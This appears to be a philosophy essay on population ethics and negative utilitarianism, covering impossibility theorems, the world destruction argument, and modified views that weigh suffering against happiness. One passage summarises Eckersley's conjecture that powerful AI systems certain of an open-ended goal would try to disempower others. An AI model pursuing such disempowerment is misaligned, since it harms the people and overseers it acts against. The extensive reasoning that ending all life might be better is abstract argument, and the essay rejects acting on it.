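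Another of Sakamoto's rankings always places the smaller population higher, and uses welfare only to compare populations of the same size. It meets a demanding list of conditions, but it ranks one person in agony above two people living very well. Sakamoto calls it absolutely unacceptable, which shows that meeting such conditions isn't enough to make a ranking acceptable.

He thinks two kinds of theory remain candidates. One kind keeps the principle that people who are unaffected by a choice should not influence how the options rank. Given some mild assumptions, such theories imply that there is a welfare level such that a large enough population just above it is better than any other population. If this level is low, the result is close to the Repugnant Conclusion. If it is high, a single person at that level is better than an enormous population just below it. The other kind gives up the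 principle, so how we should rank two futures could depend on how well people lived in the distant past.

Arrhenius's theorem also relies on an assumption about welfare itself. Carlson (2015) points out in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that the proof requires a finite number of small steps to lead from any welfare level to any other. This would be false if each level had two numbers and the second mattered only when the first numbers were equal, as in alphabetical order. Then (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on would go up forever without reaching (2, 0). Carlson shows that if welfare is like this, some rankings meet all five conditions.

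This is a real gap in the argument, but using it to escape the theorem commits us to a controversial view of lives. Thomas compares a small step to the welfare gained from eating one gram of chocolate. Carlson's escape requires that some lives differ so much that no finite series of comparably small improvements leads from one to the other. Some people believe this about the gap between extreme suffering and mild discomfort. It is harder to believe if we imagine someone's suffering easing a little at a time until only mild discomfort is left.

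### Loosening transitivity

Another option is to keep all three judgements about A, A+ and Z and deny that "better than" is transitive. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) encode the paradox in proof-checking software and suggest weakening transitivity instead of abandoning it. One weaker requirement is acyclicity, which rules out only cycles in which each option is strictly better than the one before. The three judgements meet this requirement if A+ is exactly as good as A. Someone choosing among the three could then pick A, because neither of the others is strictly better.

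But if the original ten people also gain when the ninety are added, as in the version with ten people at 11, it is natural to call the change a strict improvement. All three steps are then strict, so acyclicity fails as well.

Circles of this kind can even arise when we only ask who gains and who loses. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, describes an example by Larry Temkin:

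| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | Does not exist |
| v | 1 | Does not exist | 2 |
| w | Does not exist | 2 | 1 |

In each pair of worlds, only one person exists in both. Person 1 is better off in u than in v, person 3 is better off in v than in w, and person 2 is better off in w than in u. If a world is better whenever someone gains and no one who exists in both worlds loses, then u is better than v, v is better than w, and w is better than u. Sakamoto proves that there are also circles in which all but one of the potential people gain at each step, while the remaining one exists in only one of the two worlds, so the problem does not depend on letting a single person's gain decide which world is better.

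### Calling some populations incomparable

On some views, adding a person whose welfare is only slightly above zero makes a world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. A+ and A are then incomparable. Incomparability alone doesn't avoid Arrhenius's theorem, because the theorem already allows rankings that leave some pairs uncompared. It helps only if it means rejecting one of the theorem's conditions, by denying that one population is at least as good as another when the condition says it is.

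Another argument, from *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), targets incomparability itself. It compares two lotteries that depend on the same coin toss. Suppose that adding a life at welfare 1, or one very slightly better, always produces an outcome incomparable with the original. Ann and Ben are the only people who could exist.

| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
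|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | Does not exist | 1.01 | Does not exist |
| Ben | Does not exist | 1 | 1 | Does not exist |

Each person has a one in two chance of existing in either lottery. If Ann exists, she is better off in Lottery 2, while Ben's prospects are the same in both, so Lottery 2 seems better. But Lottery 2 results in either two people or no one, and Lottery 1 always results in one person. By assumption, neither result of Lottery 2 is comparable with either result of Lottery 1. It is hard to see how Lottery 2 could be better when none of its possible results is better than any possible result of Lottery 1.

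Someone who believes in incomparability has to reject one of these two lines of reasoning. Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural choice is to accept that a lottery can be better even though none of its results is better. They also concede that the principles behind the two arguments conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all outcomes are comparable. The conflict therefore shows that incomparability has a drawback, but does not refute it.

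### Uncertainty about the right ranking

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) treats the theorems as a reason to be uncertain about goals. He discusses AI systems whose decisions affect people's lives, such as those that allocate medical care. He argues that building one disputed answer into such a system would be irresponsible, so systems used for high-stakes decisions should not follow a single complete ranking of outcomes.

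He proposes two ways to represent the uncertainty. One is to leave some comparisons open. At least two of the three must be open, because if Z is definitely better than A+, and A+ is definitely at least as good as A, transitivity implies that Z is definitely better than A.

The other way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. If we trust all three judgements equally, we can be at most two-thirds confident in each. In general, in a circle of n steps, at least one step has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

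These results measure how uncertain we must be, but they don't include a rule for acting under that uncertainty. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human for supervision and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. A system that has probabilities could pick the option most likely to be best if it is far enough ahead, and otherwise ask for help. He notes that even this system will sometimes violate one of the conditions, if only by failing to act.

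Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain goals will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second depends on what the system is uncertain about, since a system unsure which of several rankings is right could still be confident in a harmful action that comes first in all of them.

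## Does negative utilitarianism make the empty world the best one?

Under strict negative utilitarianism, an empty world is one of the best possible worlds, but not the only one. No world can contain less suffering, so none is better, and any other world without suffering is equally good.

Untroubled, like Empty, contains no suffering, so the two tie for first place. People who cite Empty's first-place ranking often leave out this tie.

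Near-paradise ranks below Empty because of one headache. On the strict view, the gap between them is 1 unit, while the gap between Empty and Miserable is 900. If preventing Near-paradise gave somebody two headaches, a strict negative utilitarian would let it come about. The small gap makes the verdict sound less fanatical, but critics dislike it because it means that whether a thousand happy lives exist matters only as much as one headache.

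### The world destruction argument

Empty has no one in it at any time, so nobody could turn our world into it, but someone might bring our world to an end. No choice can change past suffering, so on the strict view a painless end to sentient life is better than its continuation whenever any suffering lies ahead. Mogensen (2023) also compares only histories that share our past when he discusses extinction in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. He leaves aside Schopenhauer's complaint that the Earth would have been better off as lifeless as the moon.

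The world destruction argument adds that someone who could end all life in this way would then have a duty to do it. It concludes that the theory must be false, because ending all life would be wrong. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the argument in 1955, in *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). According to Knutsson (2017), Hedenius aimed it at his own theory, which held that no good can counterbalance certain evils. Petersson (2009) explains that Hedenius had earlier believed that moral philosophy could not teach morality, and that *Fyra dygder* was his first collection of texts that took moral positions.

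In the English version of 1958, Ninian Smart went beyond the ruler with the weapon and argued that on negative utilitarian grounds any painless killing would benefit the victim, and that mourning on the victim's behalf would be irrational. Society would still need some rule against murder to prevent chaos, but the state could issue licences to kill. Even a somewhat painful killing might be justified, because the toothache and illness ahead of a person usually outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing. Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could explain why this is wicked by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. In a footnote he tried out another explanation, that conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics of this idea odd.

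Many now treat Smart's argument as a decisive objection, as Mogensen (2022) notes in *The weight of suffering*. But Mogensen also points out a gap in Smart's version, which imagines a weapon that kills only human beings. Strict negative utilitarianism counts the suffering of every sentient being, and human extinction would leave the other animals alive. Suppose that if humanity survives, humans will suffer 1,000 units in the future and other animals 5,000. If humans die out, and wild animals spread into the land they leave behind and bring animal suffering to 7,000 units, the total rises from 6,000 to 7,000. Human extinction would also end factory farming, which might make the total fall instead, so we can't tell whether the strict view favors human extinction without a good deal of information about animals.

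The difference matters for real risks such as an engineered pandemic. Mogensen observes that a pandemic capable of killing all humans would be unlikely to kill distantly related animals, because pathogens do not pass easily between genetically distant species. He thinks Smart should have said that the theory favours the extinction of all beings with welfare. Smart came close to saying this when he called the ruler a "world-exploder" and the saviour of the animals too. The correction does not affect the six worlds, where people are the only sentient beings.

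### Better outcomes and permissible acts

The ranking of outcomes implies a duty to destroy the world only if one also accepts consequentialism. Mogensen points out in *The weight of suffering* that someone who accepts such a ranking without consequentialism may still have strong reasons to conserve humanity that do not come from the ranking.

If killing is absolutely forbidden, for example, the ruler must leave the weapon alone. But a rule against killing does not answer a complaint about the ranking, because the same complaint arises in cases where nobody kills anyone else. The philosopher David Heyd's version of the argument, as Knutsson notes, mentions only collective suicide and a decision to have no more children. Similarly, if some cosmic event painlessly ended Near-paradise on the day before its one headache, nobody would have done anything wrong, but strict negative utilitarianism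 would still imply that the event made things better.

### Knutsson's five cases

Knutsson addresses the charge about killing and leaves aside the complaint about the ranking. Those who make the charge often prefer total utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism, so he asks whether their theory avoids the charge any better. Under both theories, as he states them, an act is right if no available alternative has a better result by that theory's measure. He then describes five cases in which someone can kill everyone.

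| Case | Situation | Theory that approves the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. | Negative utilitarianism |
| Paradise with Suffering | The world has become a paradise, but some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, lies ahead. | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | If life continues, future suffering will exceed future happiness. | Total utilitarianism |
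| Suboptimal Earth | New beings could replace everyone on Earth, and the future sum would be higher, perhaps only slightly. | Total utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The world has become a paradise without suffering, but replacements would have a slightly higher sum. | Total utilitarianism |

Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to permit painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people. Knutsson finds that academic writers have barely mentioned this argument since, though they still cite the one against negative utilitarianism. Even J. J. C. Smart, Ninian's brother, overlooked it when he wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only if they were a pessimist who thought sentient beings were mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that no pessimism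 is necessary, because everyone alive could be happy and their replacements happier still.

Suppose the figures for the six worlds describe the future, and someone could painlessly kill the ten people in Untroubled and replace them with the hundred people in Mixed. The replacement would be right under total utilitarianism because the sum rises from 50 to 200, even though some of the newcomers will suffer unbearably. Strict negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering rises from 0 to 400.

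As the example shows, total utilitarianism approves of killing everyone in some situations where negative utilitarianism does not. Total utilitarians might still say that their theory approves of it in fewer situations, but "fewer" means little until someone explains how to count possible situations.

Knutsson's best argument for thinking the total utilitarian cases worse is that people find killing easiest to justify when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder. A negative utilitarian who ends the world can claim to be choosing the lesser evil in the same way, but a total utilitarian who kills a happy population to replace it with a slightly happier one cannot. Knutsson thinks the extra happiness does not justify such a serious act.

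Knutsson also argues that the end of life on Earth would be less of a loss than people assume, because most sentient beings fare badly. As evidence he cites two experts' scores for the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. The economist F. Bailey Norwood gave caged laying hens −8, and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −7. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood gave 3 and Shields −8. Knutsson calls these scores judgement calls and considers Norwood's too optimistic. He adds that many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young.

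Supporters of replacement can appeal to the imagination instead. The total utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has described a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and asked why humanity would not step down in favour of such beings. Knutsson says that Tännsjö may have meant a peaceful, gradual replacement. A negative utilitarian can answer by describing the torture that future technology might make possible, and asking why humanity would not step down to spare the victims.

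### Would killing everyone ever be the best option?

Utilitarians often respond to examples in which their theory seems to require a terrible act by saying that the act would never be the best one in real life. Knutsson tries this defence for both negative and traditional utilitarianism and finds the considerations mixed.

Negative utilitarians aim to reduce suffering, but even the death of every sentient being on Earth might not reduce it in the long run. Beings that suffer could evolve again, and a later civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. If humans survived, they might one day relieve suffering elsewhere, though they might also multiply it by settling other planets.

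Knutsson cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as holding that artificial intelligence with general human-level ability is the only known technology highly likely to cause complete human extinction. Such a system might also spread beyond Earth and create vastly more sentient beings, which gives a negative utilitarian strong reason not to want it. A total utilitarian might welcome the new beings if they were happy, but would have to consider the risk of filling the universe with misery instead. Knutsson expects that a careful and peaceful approach would look best to total utilitarians too.

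He tentatively concludes that the two theories are about equally likely to recommend killing everyone in practice, so anyone who thinks negative utilitarianism is more dangerous would need to explain why.

Another common defence is that utilitarians should not calculate the results of each act, but should train themselves to follow firm rules and never consider killing. Knutsson argues that this defence fails for both theories. The training doesn't change the test of right action, so killing everyone could still be right even if a well-trained person would refuse to do it. The best training might also differ from person to person, and it might be best for a president, for example, to be prepared to kill in special circumstances. And if utilitarians should ever calculate results, they should do so when making a decision about the whole future.

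### What parity achieves

If Knutsson is right, total utilitarians should not reject negative utilitarianism because of the world destruction argument. This matters because they have often used that argument. But his conclusion covers only these two theories, so a reader who finds all five verdicts monstrous can reject both. A firm rule against killing innocent people avoids all five. Adding other values without such a rule may not be enough. Knutsson imagines a theory that also values beauty and courage, and points out that it could approve of courageously destroying the world to make room for a happier and more beautiful one.

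His lesser-evil argument is also weaker in Paradise with Suffering than in Elimination. The vet and the police officer prevent severe harm, while someone who kills a thousand happy people to prevent a headache prevents only a minor one. And the negative utilitarian cannot appeal to the misery of life on Earth, because the case describes a paradise.

Untroubled raises a problem that Knutsson's list does not include. He uses a test of right action under which an act is right if no alternative leads to less suffering. Painlessly killing the ten people in Untroubled leads to no suffering, and neither does leaving them alone. Both acts are right, and the killer needs no reason. Under total utilitarianism, this killing is wrong unless something better takes the victims' place.

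The parity is weaker still if nobody has to be killed. Suppose no one exists yet and someone must choose which world to create. Suboptimal Paradise then becomes a choice between two paradises, one slightly happier than the other, and few people would object to choosing the happier one. Paradise with Suffering becomes a choice between Near-paradise and Empty, and the strict view still ranks Empty higher because of the headache in Near-paradise. Removing the killing therefore removes most of the objection to replacement but not the objection to preferring Empty.

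Total utilitarianism also has a troubling implication, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. To defend negative utilitarianism on this basis, one would have to argue separately that this ranking is worse than placing Empty above Near-paradise.

### Recasting the end of a world as a refusal to create one

A minimalist axiology is a theory of value on which there are only bads to reduce and no independent goods to add. Strict negative utilitarianism is one example. In *Minimalist Axiologies*, Ajantaival (2024) accepts that no world could be better than an empty one on such a view, at least if experiences are all that matters. But he objects to calling the empty world the minimalist's only ideal, because a world of completely untroubled lives is equally good and far more people would welcome it. Minimalists and others could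 then work toward the same future, provided that such lives are possible.

He then supposes that they are unavailable, and that the only choice is between ending an imperfect world and letting it continue. He suspects that two biases distort people's answers. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things are, and omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. A reversal test can expose them. Someone who opposes giving patients pain relief, even when the change would have no downside, would ask whether they would take it away from patients who already had it. If they wouldn't, they may simply be resisting change.

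Applied to a whole world, the test works as follows:

- At time T, someone outside the world can end it at once or let it go on.
- If only the results for experience matter, letting it go on from T is equivalent to creating a world that begins at T and is exactly the same from then on.
- Ending it is equivalent to not creating that world.
- The chooser should therefore ask whether they would create it.

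To exclude other considerations, Ajantaival imagines that each inhabitant lives alone in a simulation and affects no one else, and that the choice doesn't affect the chooser.

The test helps his case with Miserable. Some people would hesitate to end that world if it already existed, but hardly anyone would create a hundred people with 900 units of suffering and 100 of happiness. The test helps much less with Near-paradise. Many people would gladly create a thousand very happy people even if it meant one headache, so a bias towards existing things cannot explain their wish to see that world continue. The test also assumes that ending lives is equivalent to not starting them, which some critics deny. People who already exist have plans and want to go on living. Ajantaival notes that a minimalist who counts frustrated preferences or premature death as bad could object to ending a world for this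 reason. This objection would not apply to leaving the world uncreated.

Ajantaival describes a near-perfect paradise with any number of blissful and meaningful lives, in which one being has a single moment of discomfort just severe enough to count as a problem. He concedes that, all else being equal, minimalist views of the kind he discusses favour ending this world before the discomfort occurs.

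He offers two explanations of why this may seem more wrong than it is. The thought of a world ending may disturb us more than the moment of discomfort would disturb anyone in it, and we may then mistake our own need for security and meaning for a fact about the outcome. We may also worry that others will think we are against life. Either could influence our judgment, but neither shows that the judgment is mistaken. A person can put both worries aside and still think that a thousand happy lives are worth a headache. Knutsson's claim that nothing has positive final value would rule this out, and so would Ajantaival's rejection of independent goods. But critics reject those claims, so the explanations will mainly persuade people who already accept the claims.

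Ajantaival's other reply, like Knutsson's, compares negative utilitarianism with rival theories, but it covers how they rank outcomes as well as what they imply about killing. He calls theories on which enough good can make up for any bad "offsetting views", and total utilitarianism is the standard example. Suppose that everyone in a world is perfectly content and lacks nothing, but never feels anything that a total utilitarian would count as positive happiness. That world scores 0. An alternative with 10,000 units of intense bliss, ending in a hell with 9,000 units of suffering, scores 1,000, so total utilitarianism ranks it higher. Total utilitarianism also counts it as an improvement to add a few lives of the worst possible misery if this makes a vast and already blissful population slightly happier.

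A small pain can also determine whether ending a world is better under total utilitarianism. A future with 100 units of happiness and 100 of suffering scores zero. One more headache lowers the score to −1, which makes ending that world the better outcome. The parallel is only partial, because the headache matters there only when everything else balances out, and one extra unit of happiness would cancel it, whereas nothing would cancel it in Near-paradise. The example of the hell at the end is more troubling for total utilitarians, and someone who thinks it worse than the loss of Near-paradise has a reason to prefer the minimalist ranking.

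### Reasons for nonviolence in practice

Ajantaival insists that none of this gives anyone a reason to try to destroy the real world. He warns against treating an empty world as a utopia that everyone must help to reach. A consequentialist judges an action by its expected results over all of time, including the chance that it fails and makes matters worse. The last step to a perfect state is worth no more than any other step of the same size, but people easily lose sight of this. In one study he cites, participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, though most agreed on reflection that saving 230 was the better choice. Similarly, someone focused on ending all suffering on Earth might overlook a chance to prevent far more suffering elsewhere.

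Because of that larger danger, he thinks minimalists should concentrate on preventing futures with suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. This requires cooperation among people with different values, nearly all of whom would also want to avoid such futures. A minority that tried to end the world by force would probably fail, would make enemies of much larger groups, and could leave behind a more ruthless world in which the worst outcomes were more likely. Like Knutsson, he doubts whether extinction would reduce suffering at all, given wild animals, later evolution and other possible civilisations.

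Ajantaival therefore recommends "pragmatically absolute nonviolence". People are good at persuading themselves that their own case is the exception, so he wants minimalists to make the rule part of their character instead of recalculating each time. He adds that minimalists can value a person's life for what it does for others, and can protect even a life with more bad than good, because respect for life prevents a great deal of suffering. Minimalists also have fewer excuses for causing harm than total utilitarians do, since they can justify it only to prevent greater harm, not to create happiness.

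These are good reasons against violence, and they answer the suspicion that every sincere negative utilitarian is a threat. They do not answer the theoretical objection, because they all depend on facts that the thought experiment can change. Smart's weapon already works instantly and painlessly. We can suppose that it also reaches every sentient being and prevents life from evolving again, and that the person deciding whether to use it is certain of all this. Then there would be no enemies left, no norms to weaken and no other civilisation to take over. Ajantaival accepts that under such assumptions the theory favours ending an imperfect world. He rightly regards them as completely unrealistic, but the example can still show how the theory ranks outcomes, because that does not depend on what anyone is likely to do.

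The practical reasons for sparing people are also odd. If Near-paradise were one planet among many, a negative utilitarian might leave its inhabitants alone because killing them would damage peace elsewhere. Most people would say the inhabitants' own lives are reason enough. Total utilitarians have a similar problem when they refuse to replace a happy population only because the attempt might go wrong, although they at least count the happiness of the people they spare.

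Ajantaival mentions a firmer barrier, which is to give up pure consequentialism. A minimalist can believe in rights or duties that forbid killing even when it would reduce suffering. Critics reply that if life contains no independent goods, painless killing arguably does the victim no harm, so a duty not to harm would not rule it out. The duty has to forbid killing itself, or protect a person's right to decide about their own life.

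With that duty in place, no one may use the weapon. But suppose an asteroid will painlessly end Near-paradise tomorrow, and someone could deflect it by pressing a button. A ban on killing does not require them to press it, and letting the asteroid hit is better on the strict ranking. To require the rescue, the minimalist would need a further duty to save lives, strong enough to override the ranking.

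## Can a modified negative utilitarianism prefer an inhabited world?

If only bad things count, an inhabited world can at best tie with Empty. A negative utilitarian who wants to rank an inhabited world higher therefore has to give happiness some role in the ranking. Some of the proposals below do this. Others count more things as bad or restrict what people may do, which changes the verdict on ending a world more than the verdict on never creating one.

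### Strong and weak negativism

The most detailed classification of these views comes from an essay on the ethics of energy use. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) imagine a uranium mine that gives some people nearby cancer but provides electricity that makes a great many others, who would have lived well without it, slightly happier. Under total utilitarianism, the mine is justified if enough people use the electricity. They call this kind of result the Absurdity: however badly some people's lives go, enough slight gains for people who are already well off can make up for it. They find the same fault within a single life, since total utilitarianism would also justify a medicine that made childhood miserable if it made enough moments of adult life just noticeably better.

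They wanted a negative utilitarianism without this fault, and they count themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family", as Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-Point Critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* notes. They call a view strong negativism if it gives all the weight to suffering, and weak negativism if it gives some weight to happiness but more to suffering.

Strict negative utilitarianism is a strong form, and it does not avoid the Absurdity. Suppose a scientist can spare happy people the discomfort of colds, but only through experiments that cause the subjects horrendous pain. If there are enough colds, curing them reduces total suffering, so the strict view justifies the experiments. Ranking the six worlds can lead to the same result. If everyone in Near-paradise had one headache, that world would contain 1,000 units of suffering and rank below Miserable,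 which contains 900, much of it unbearable.

Other strong forms do not count all of the suffering, so it matters who suffers. Suppose that everyone in Mixed has 6 units of happiness and that ten people bear all the suffering, 40 units each. Ten lives are then at −34 and the other ninety at 6. Suppose also that everyone in Miserable is at −8, and that even the person with the headache in Near-paradise has a good life. One strong form adds up only the lives below zero. On this form, Mixed has 340 units of badness, Miserable has 800 and the other four worlds have none, so Near-paradise ties with Empty.

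This form overlooks suffering in a life that is good overall. Arrhenius and Bykvist describe a person who has had 20 units of happiness and faces either 18 units of suffering or 1. Her life totals 2 or 19, above zero either way, so this form counts the two futures as equally good. Another strong form ignores suffering milder than some fixed level. It therefore prefers a world where billions suffer just below that level to one where a single person suffers beyond it and everyone else is happy.

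No strong form of negative utilitarianism attaches value to happiness that can be had without any suffering. Suppose a new heart would give a patient many more years, free of suffering and happier than any before. A strong negativist who looks only at experience has no reason to care whether she gets it. Arrhenius and Bykvist think that even a convinced negativist should reject this indifference, since there is no suffering to weigh against the patient's happiness.

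### Happiness as a tie-breaker

The smallest change to negative utilitarianism is to let happiness break ties. Of two worlds, the one with less suffering is better, and if they contain the same amount, the one with more happiness is better. Suffering then has lexical priority, meaning that any difference in suffering, however small, outweighs any difference in happiness.

Untroubled now ranks first, Empty and Mindless tie for second, and Near-paradise, Mixed and Miserable follow in that order. Under the strict view, painlessly killing the ten people in Untroubled was no worse than leaving them alone. With the tie-breaker, killing them is wrong because it removes happiness and prevents no suffering.

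But Near-paradise still ranks below Empty because of one headache. Arrhenius and Bykvist object that the view likewise forbids prolonging a single life if the extra years contain a slight pain, however happy they would be. Among worlds without suffering, the view is total utilitarianism, so it ranks population Z, with a hundred lives at happiness level 2, above population A, with ten at 10. Using average happiness as the tie-breaker would reverse that order, but it would also rank one person at 11 above a million at 10.

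Applying the rule to whole lives, as one of Sakamoto's rankings does, improves the result. Only lives below zero then take priority, and Near-paradise has none, so it ranks first, ahead of Untroubled, Empty and Mindless, Mixed, and Miserable. The view therefore ranks an imperfect inhabited world above an empty one, but this requires ignoring any suffering that a person's own happiness outweighs, including a dreadful childhood in an otherwise good life.

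Arrhenius and Bykvist also show that the original problem returns if even one life is bad. Suppose someone's life is at −9.9, and a slight pain in the last minute would lower it to −10. Painlessly ending the world before that minute is then better, even if everyone else would have gone on living very well.

Some lexical views give priority to the worst-off person rather than to a total. These views lead to choices that are hard to accept even where no one suffers. In one of Arrhenius and Bykvist's examples, four people could each have a welfare of 21, or one could have 20.9 and the other three 60. The equal outcome ranks higher on such a view, although it gives three people 39 units less each and the fourth only 0.1 more. If priority goes to the worst single moment, a life with one moment at −8 and any number of moments at −7 ranks above a short life with one moment at −9 and two at −1.

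### Extra weight on suffering

A different approach drops lexical priority and multiplies suffering by a fixed number k:

w is better than v when H(w) − k × S(w) is greater than H(v) − k × S(v).

With k = 1, this is total utilitarianism. With k = 2, Near-paradise scores 10,000 − 2 = 9,998, Untroubled 50, Empty and Mindless 0, Mixed 600 − 800 = −200 and Miserable 100 − 1,800 = −1,700. Near-paradise ranks above Empty and Mixed ranks below it, and the whole order is the same for every k between 1.5 and 9,950.

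The weakness is that adding enough happy people to Mixed makes it better than Empty, although nobody in it suffers any less. Forty-one more people like those in Untroubled, with 5 units of happiness each, would add 205 units and raise the score of Mixed to 5. A larger fixed weight failed to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion for the same reason, and Arrhenius and Bykvist find that it does not avoid the Absurdity either.

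### A limit on the value of happiness

Arrhenius and Bykvist's own theory keeps the trade between happiness and suffering but puts a ceiling on what happiness can contribute. It works in three steps:

- Each happy moment has a value that rises with its intensity but never passes a limit, g. The badness of an unhappy moment has no limit.
- Within a life, the unhappy moments count in full. The happy ones count in order from the best down: the best in full, the next multiplied by a number α below 1, the one after that by α², and so on. However many happy moments a life contains, its value cannot exceed g/(1 − α).
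- Across people, bad lives count in full, and good lives count in the same diminishing way, with a number β in place of α.

Suppose α is 0.9 and the moments in a very dull life are worth at most 10 each. Their total value is less than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, however many there are. A life with two splendid moments worth 100 each has a value of 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190, so it is better than a dull life of any length.

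We can apply the theory to the six worlds by skipping the first two steps, treating each person's happiness minus suffering as the value of that person's life, and setting β at 0.9. Arrhenius and Bykvist developed the theory for choices that affect only existing people, so comparing whole populations with Empty takes it further than they did in that part of the essay.

| World | Suffering counts double | Limited value of happiness |
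|---|---|---|
| Near-paradise | 9,998 | About 100 |
| Untroubled | 50 | About 33 |
| Empty and Mindless | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | −200 | About −280 |
| Miserable | −1,700 | −800 |

The two theories rank the worlds in the same order but differ on what could change it. Under the limited theory, the ninety good lives in Mixed are worth almost 60 in total, and adding any number of equally good lives would keep their total below 60. The bad lives are worth −340, so no such addition would rank Mixed above Empty. The theory also ranks A above Z, since ten lives at 10 are worth about 65 and a hundred lives at 2 are worth less than 20.

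Arrhenius and Bykvist admit that the theory fails when everyone concerned has a bad life, because nothing limits the gains in that case. They imagine a doctor in a refugee camp who can give medicine either to one patient or to all the others. If the doctor treats the one, everybody has a period of illness worth −6. If the doctor treats the others, their periods are worth −5, but the one patient's is worth −100. The theory favours treating the others if there are more than 94 of them.

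A more serious difficulty for inhabited worlds is that the ceiling applies to happiness but not to suffering. Suppose one life in a million is at −34 and all the rest are at 10. With a million people, the good lives are worth about 100 and the world's total is about 66, well above Empty. With three million people in the same proportions, the good lives are still worth about 100, but the three bad ones come to −102, so the world falls below Empty. A β closer to 1 raises the population at which this happens, but it happens for any β below 1. So the theory can rank a small inhabited future above an empty one and a large inhabited future below it, even if each person has the same prospects in both.

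### A threshold for unbearable suffering

Many people who would accept a headache for the sake of a good life still deny that happiness can outweigh torture. A threshold view says that no happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity, but that ordinary trade-offs apply to milder suffering. It ranks worlds higher the less suffering they contain beyond the threshold, and breaks ties by happiness minus milder suffering. Near-paradise comes first, followed by Untroubled, then Empty and Mindless tied, then Mixed, then Miserable. No amount of added happiness can lift Mixed above Empty, whatever the size of either population in Mixed.

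One way to place the threshold is to ask the person who is suffering. Their suffering is beyond the threshold if, at that moment, they would not agree to continue it in return for anything later. This is less arbitrary than picking a number on a scale of pain, and it respects the judgement of the person who knows what the pain is like. But someone in agony may refuse an offer that they would have accepted an hour earlier and would welcome an hour later. The test also needs to be extended to babies and animals, who cannot consider the offer. And two people in equal pain may answer differently because one is more tired or more stubborn.

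The main argument against any threshold proceeds by small steps. Suppose there are a hundred levels of pain, from torture at level 100 down to a mild headache at level 1, and each pain lasts an hour. It seems worse for ten people to be at level 99 than for one to be at level 100, because the pain is almost as bad and ten times as many people feel it. By the same reasoning, a hundred people at level 98 are worse still. After 99 steps we reach 10⁹⁹ people with a mild headache. If "worse than" is transitive, their headaches are worse than the torture. But the threshold view allows enough happiness to outweigh any number of headaches. That happiness must then outweigh the torture too, which the view denies.

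A defender can reject one of the steps. If consent sets the threshold, there is a level of pain at which a person would still agree to go on and a level just above it at which they would not. The defender can hold that the difference between these levels matters more than any number of people. This reply is consistent, but it puts enormous moral weight on a change that the sufferer might barely notice. Carlson's way of avoiding Arrhenius's theorem met the same difficulty about small improvements.

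Others prefer a softer break. They might say that ten people at level 59 are worse than one at level 60, but that a million people at level 60 are worse than any number at level 59. Both claims can't be true if each person at a given level adds the same amount of badness, since ten million people at level 59 would then be worse than a million at level 60. So the softer break requires each additional person in pain to add less badness than the last, even though their pain is just as severe.

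One can also treat the steps as a case of vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing all of them does. Similarly, the claim made at each step down the scale of pain may be nearly but not quite true, and the small errors accumulate over 99 steps. This explains why the argument is tempting even though it fails. But this view gives no definite answer to whether happiness can outweigh pains in a middle range, so the theory cannot rank every world against Empty. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) includes an essay on the variety of views that give unbearable suffering priority over mild discomfort, so a single sharp line is not the only option.

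### Frustrated preferences, early deaths and violated rights

Some negative utilitarians leave happiness out when ranking outcomes and change what counts as bad. In the German survey *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) finds no version based on pleasure and pain satisfactory as a theory of benevolence, but thinks two based on preferences deserve further study.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. In a passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, giving a thirsty person water is good because it prevents the frustration of a wish, but making someone thirsty and then giving them water achieves nothing.

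An inhabited world then ties with Empty only if no one in it ever has a frustrated preference, and Untroubled isn't guaranteed to meet that condition. Its ten people never suffer, but if two of them play chess and both want to win, at least one won't get what they want, even if losing doesn't hurt. If that happens even once, Untroubled ranks below Empty. Near-paradise, Mixed and Miserable presumably rank below Empty too.

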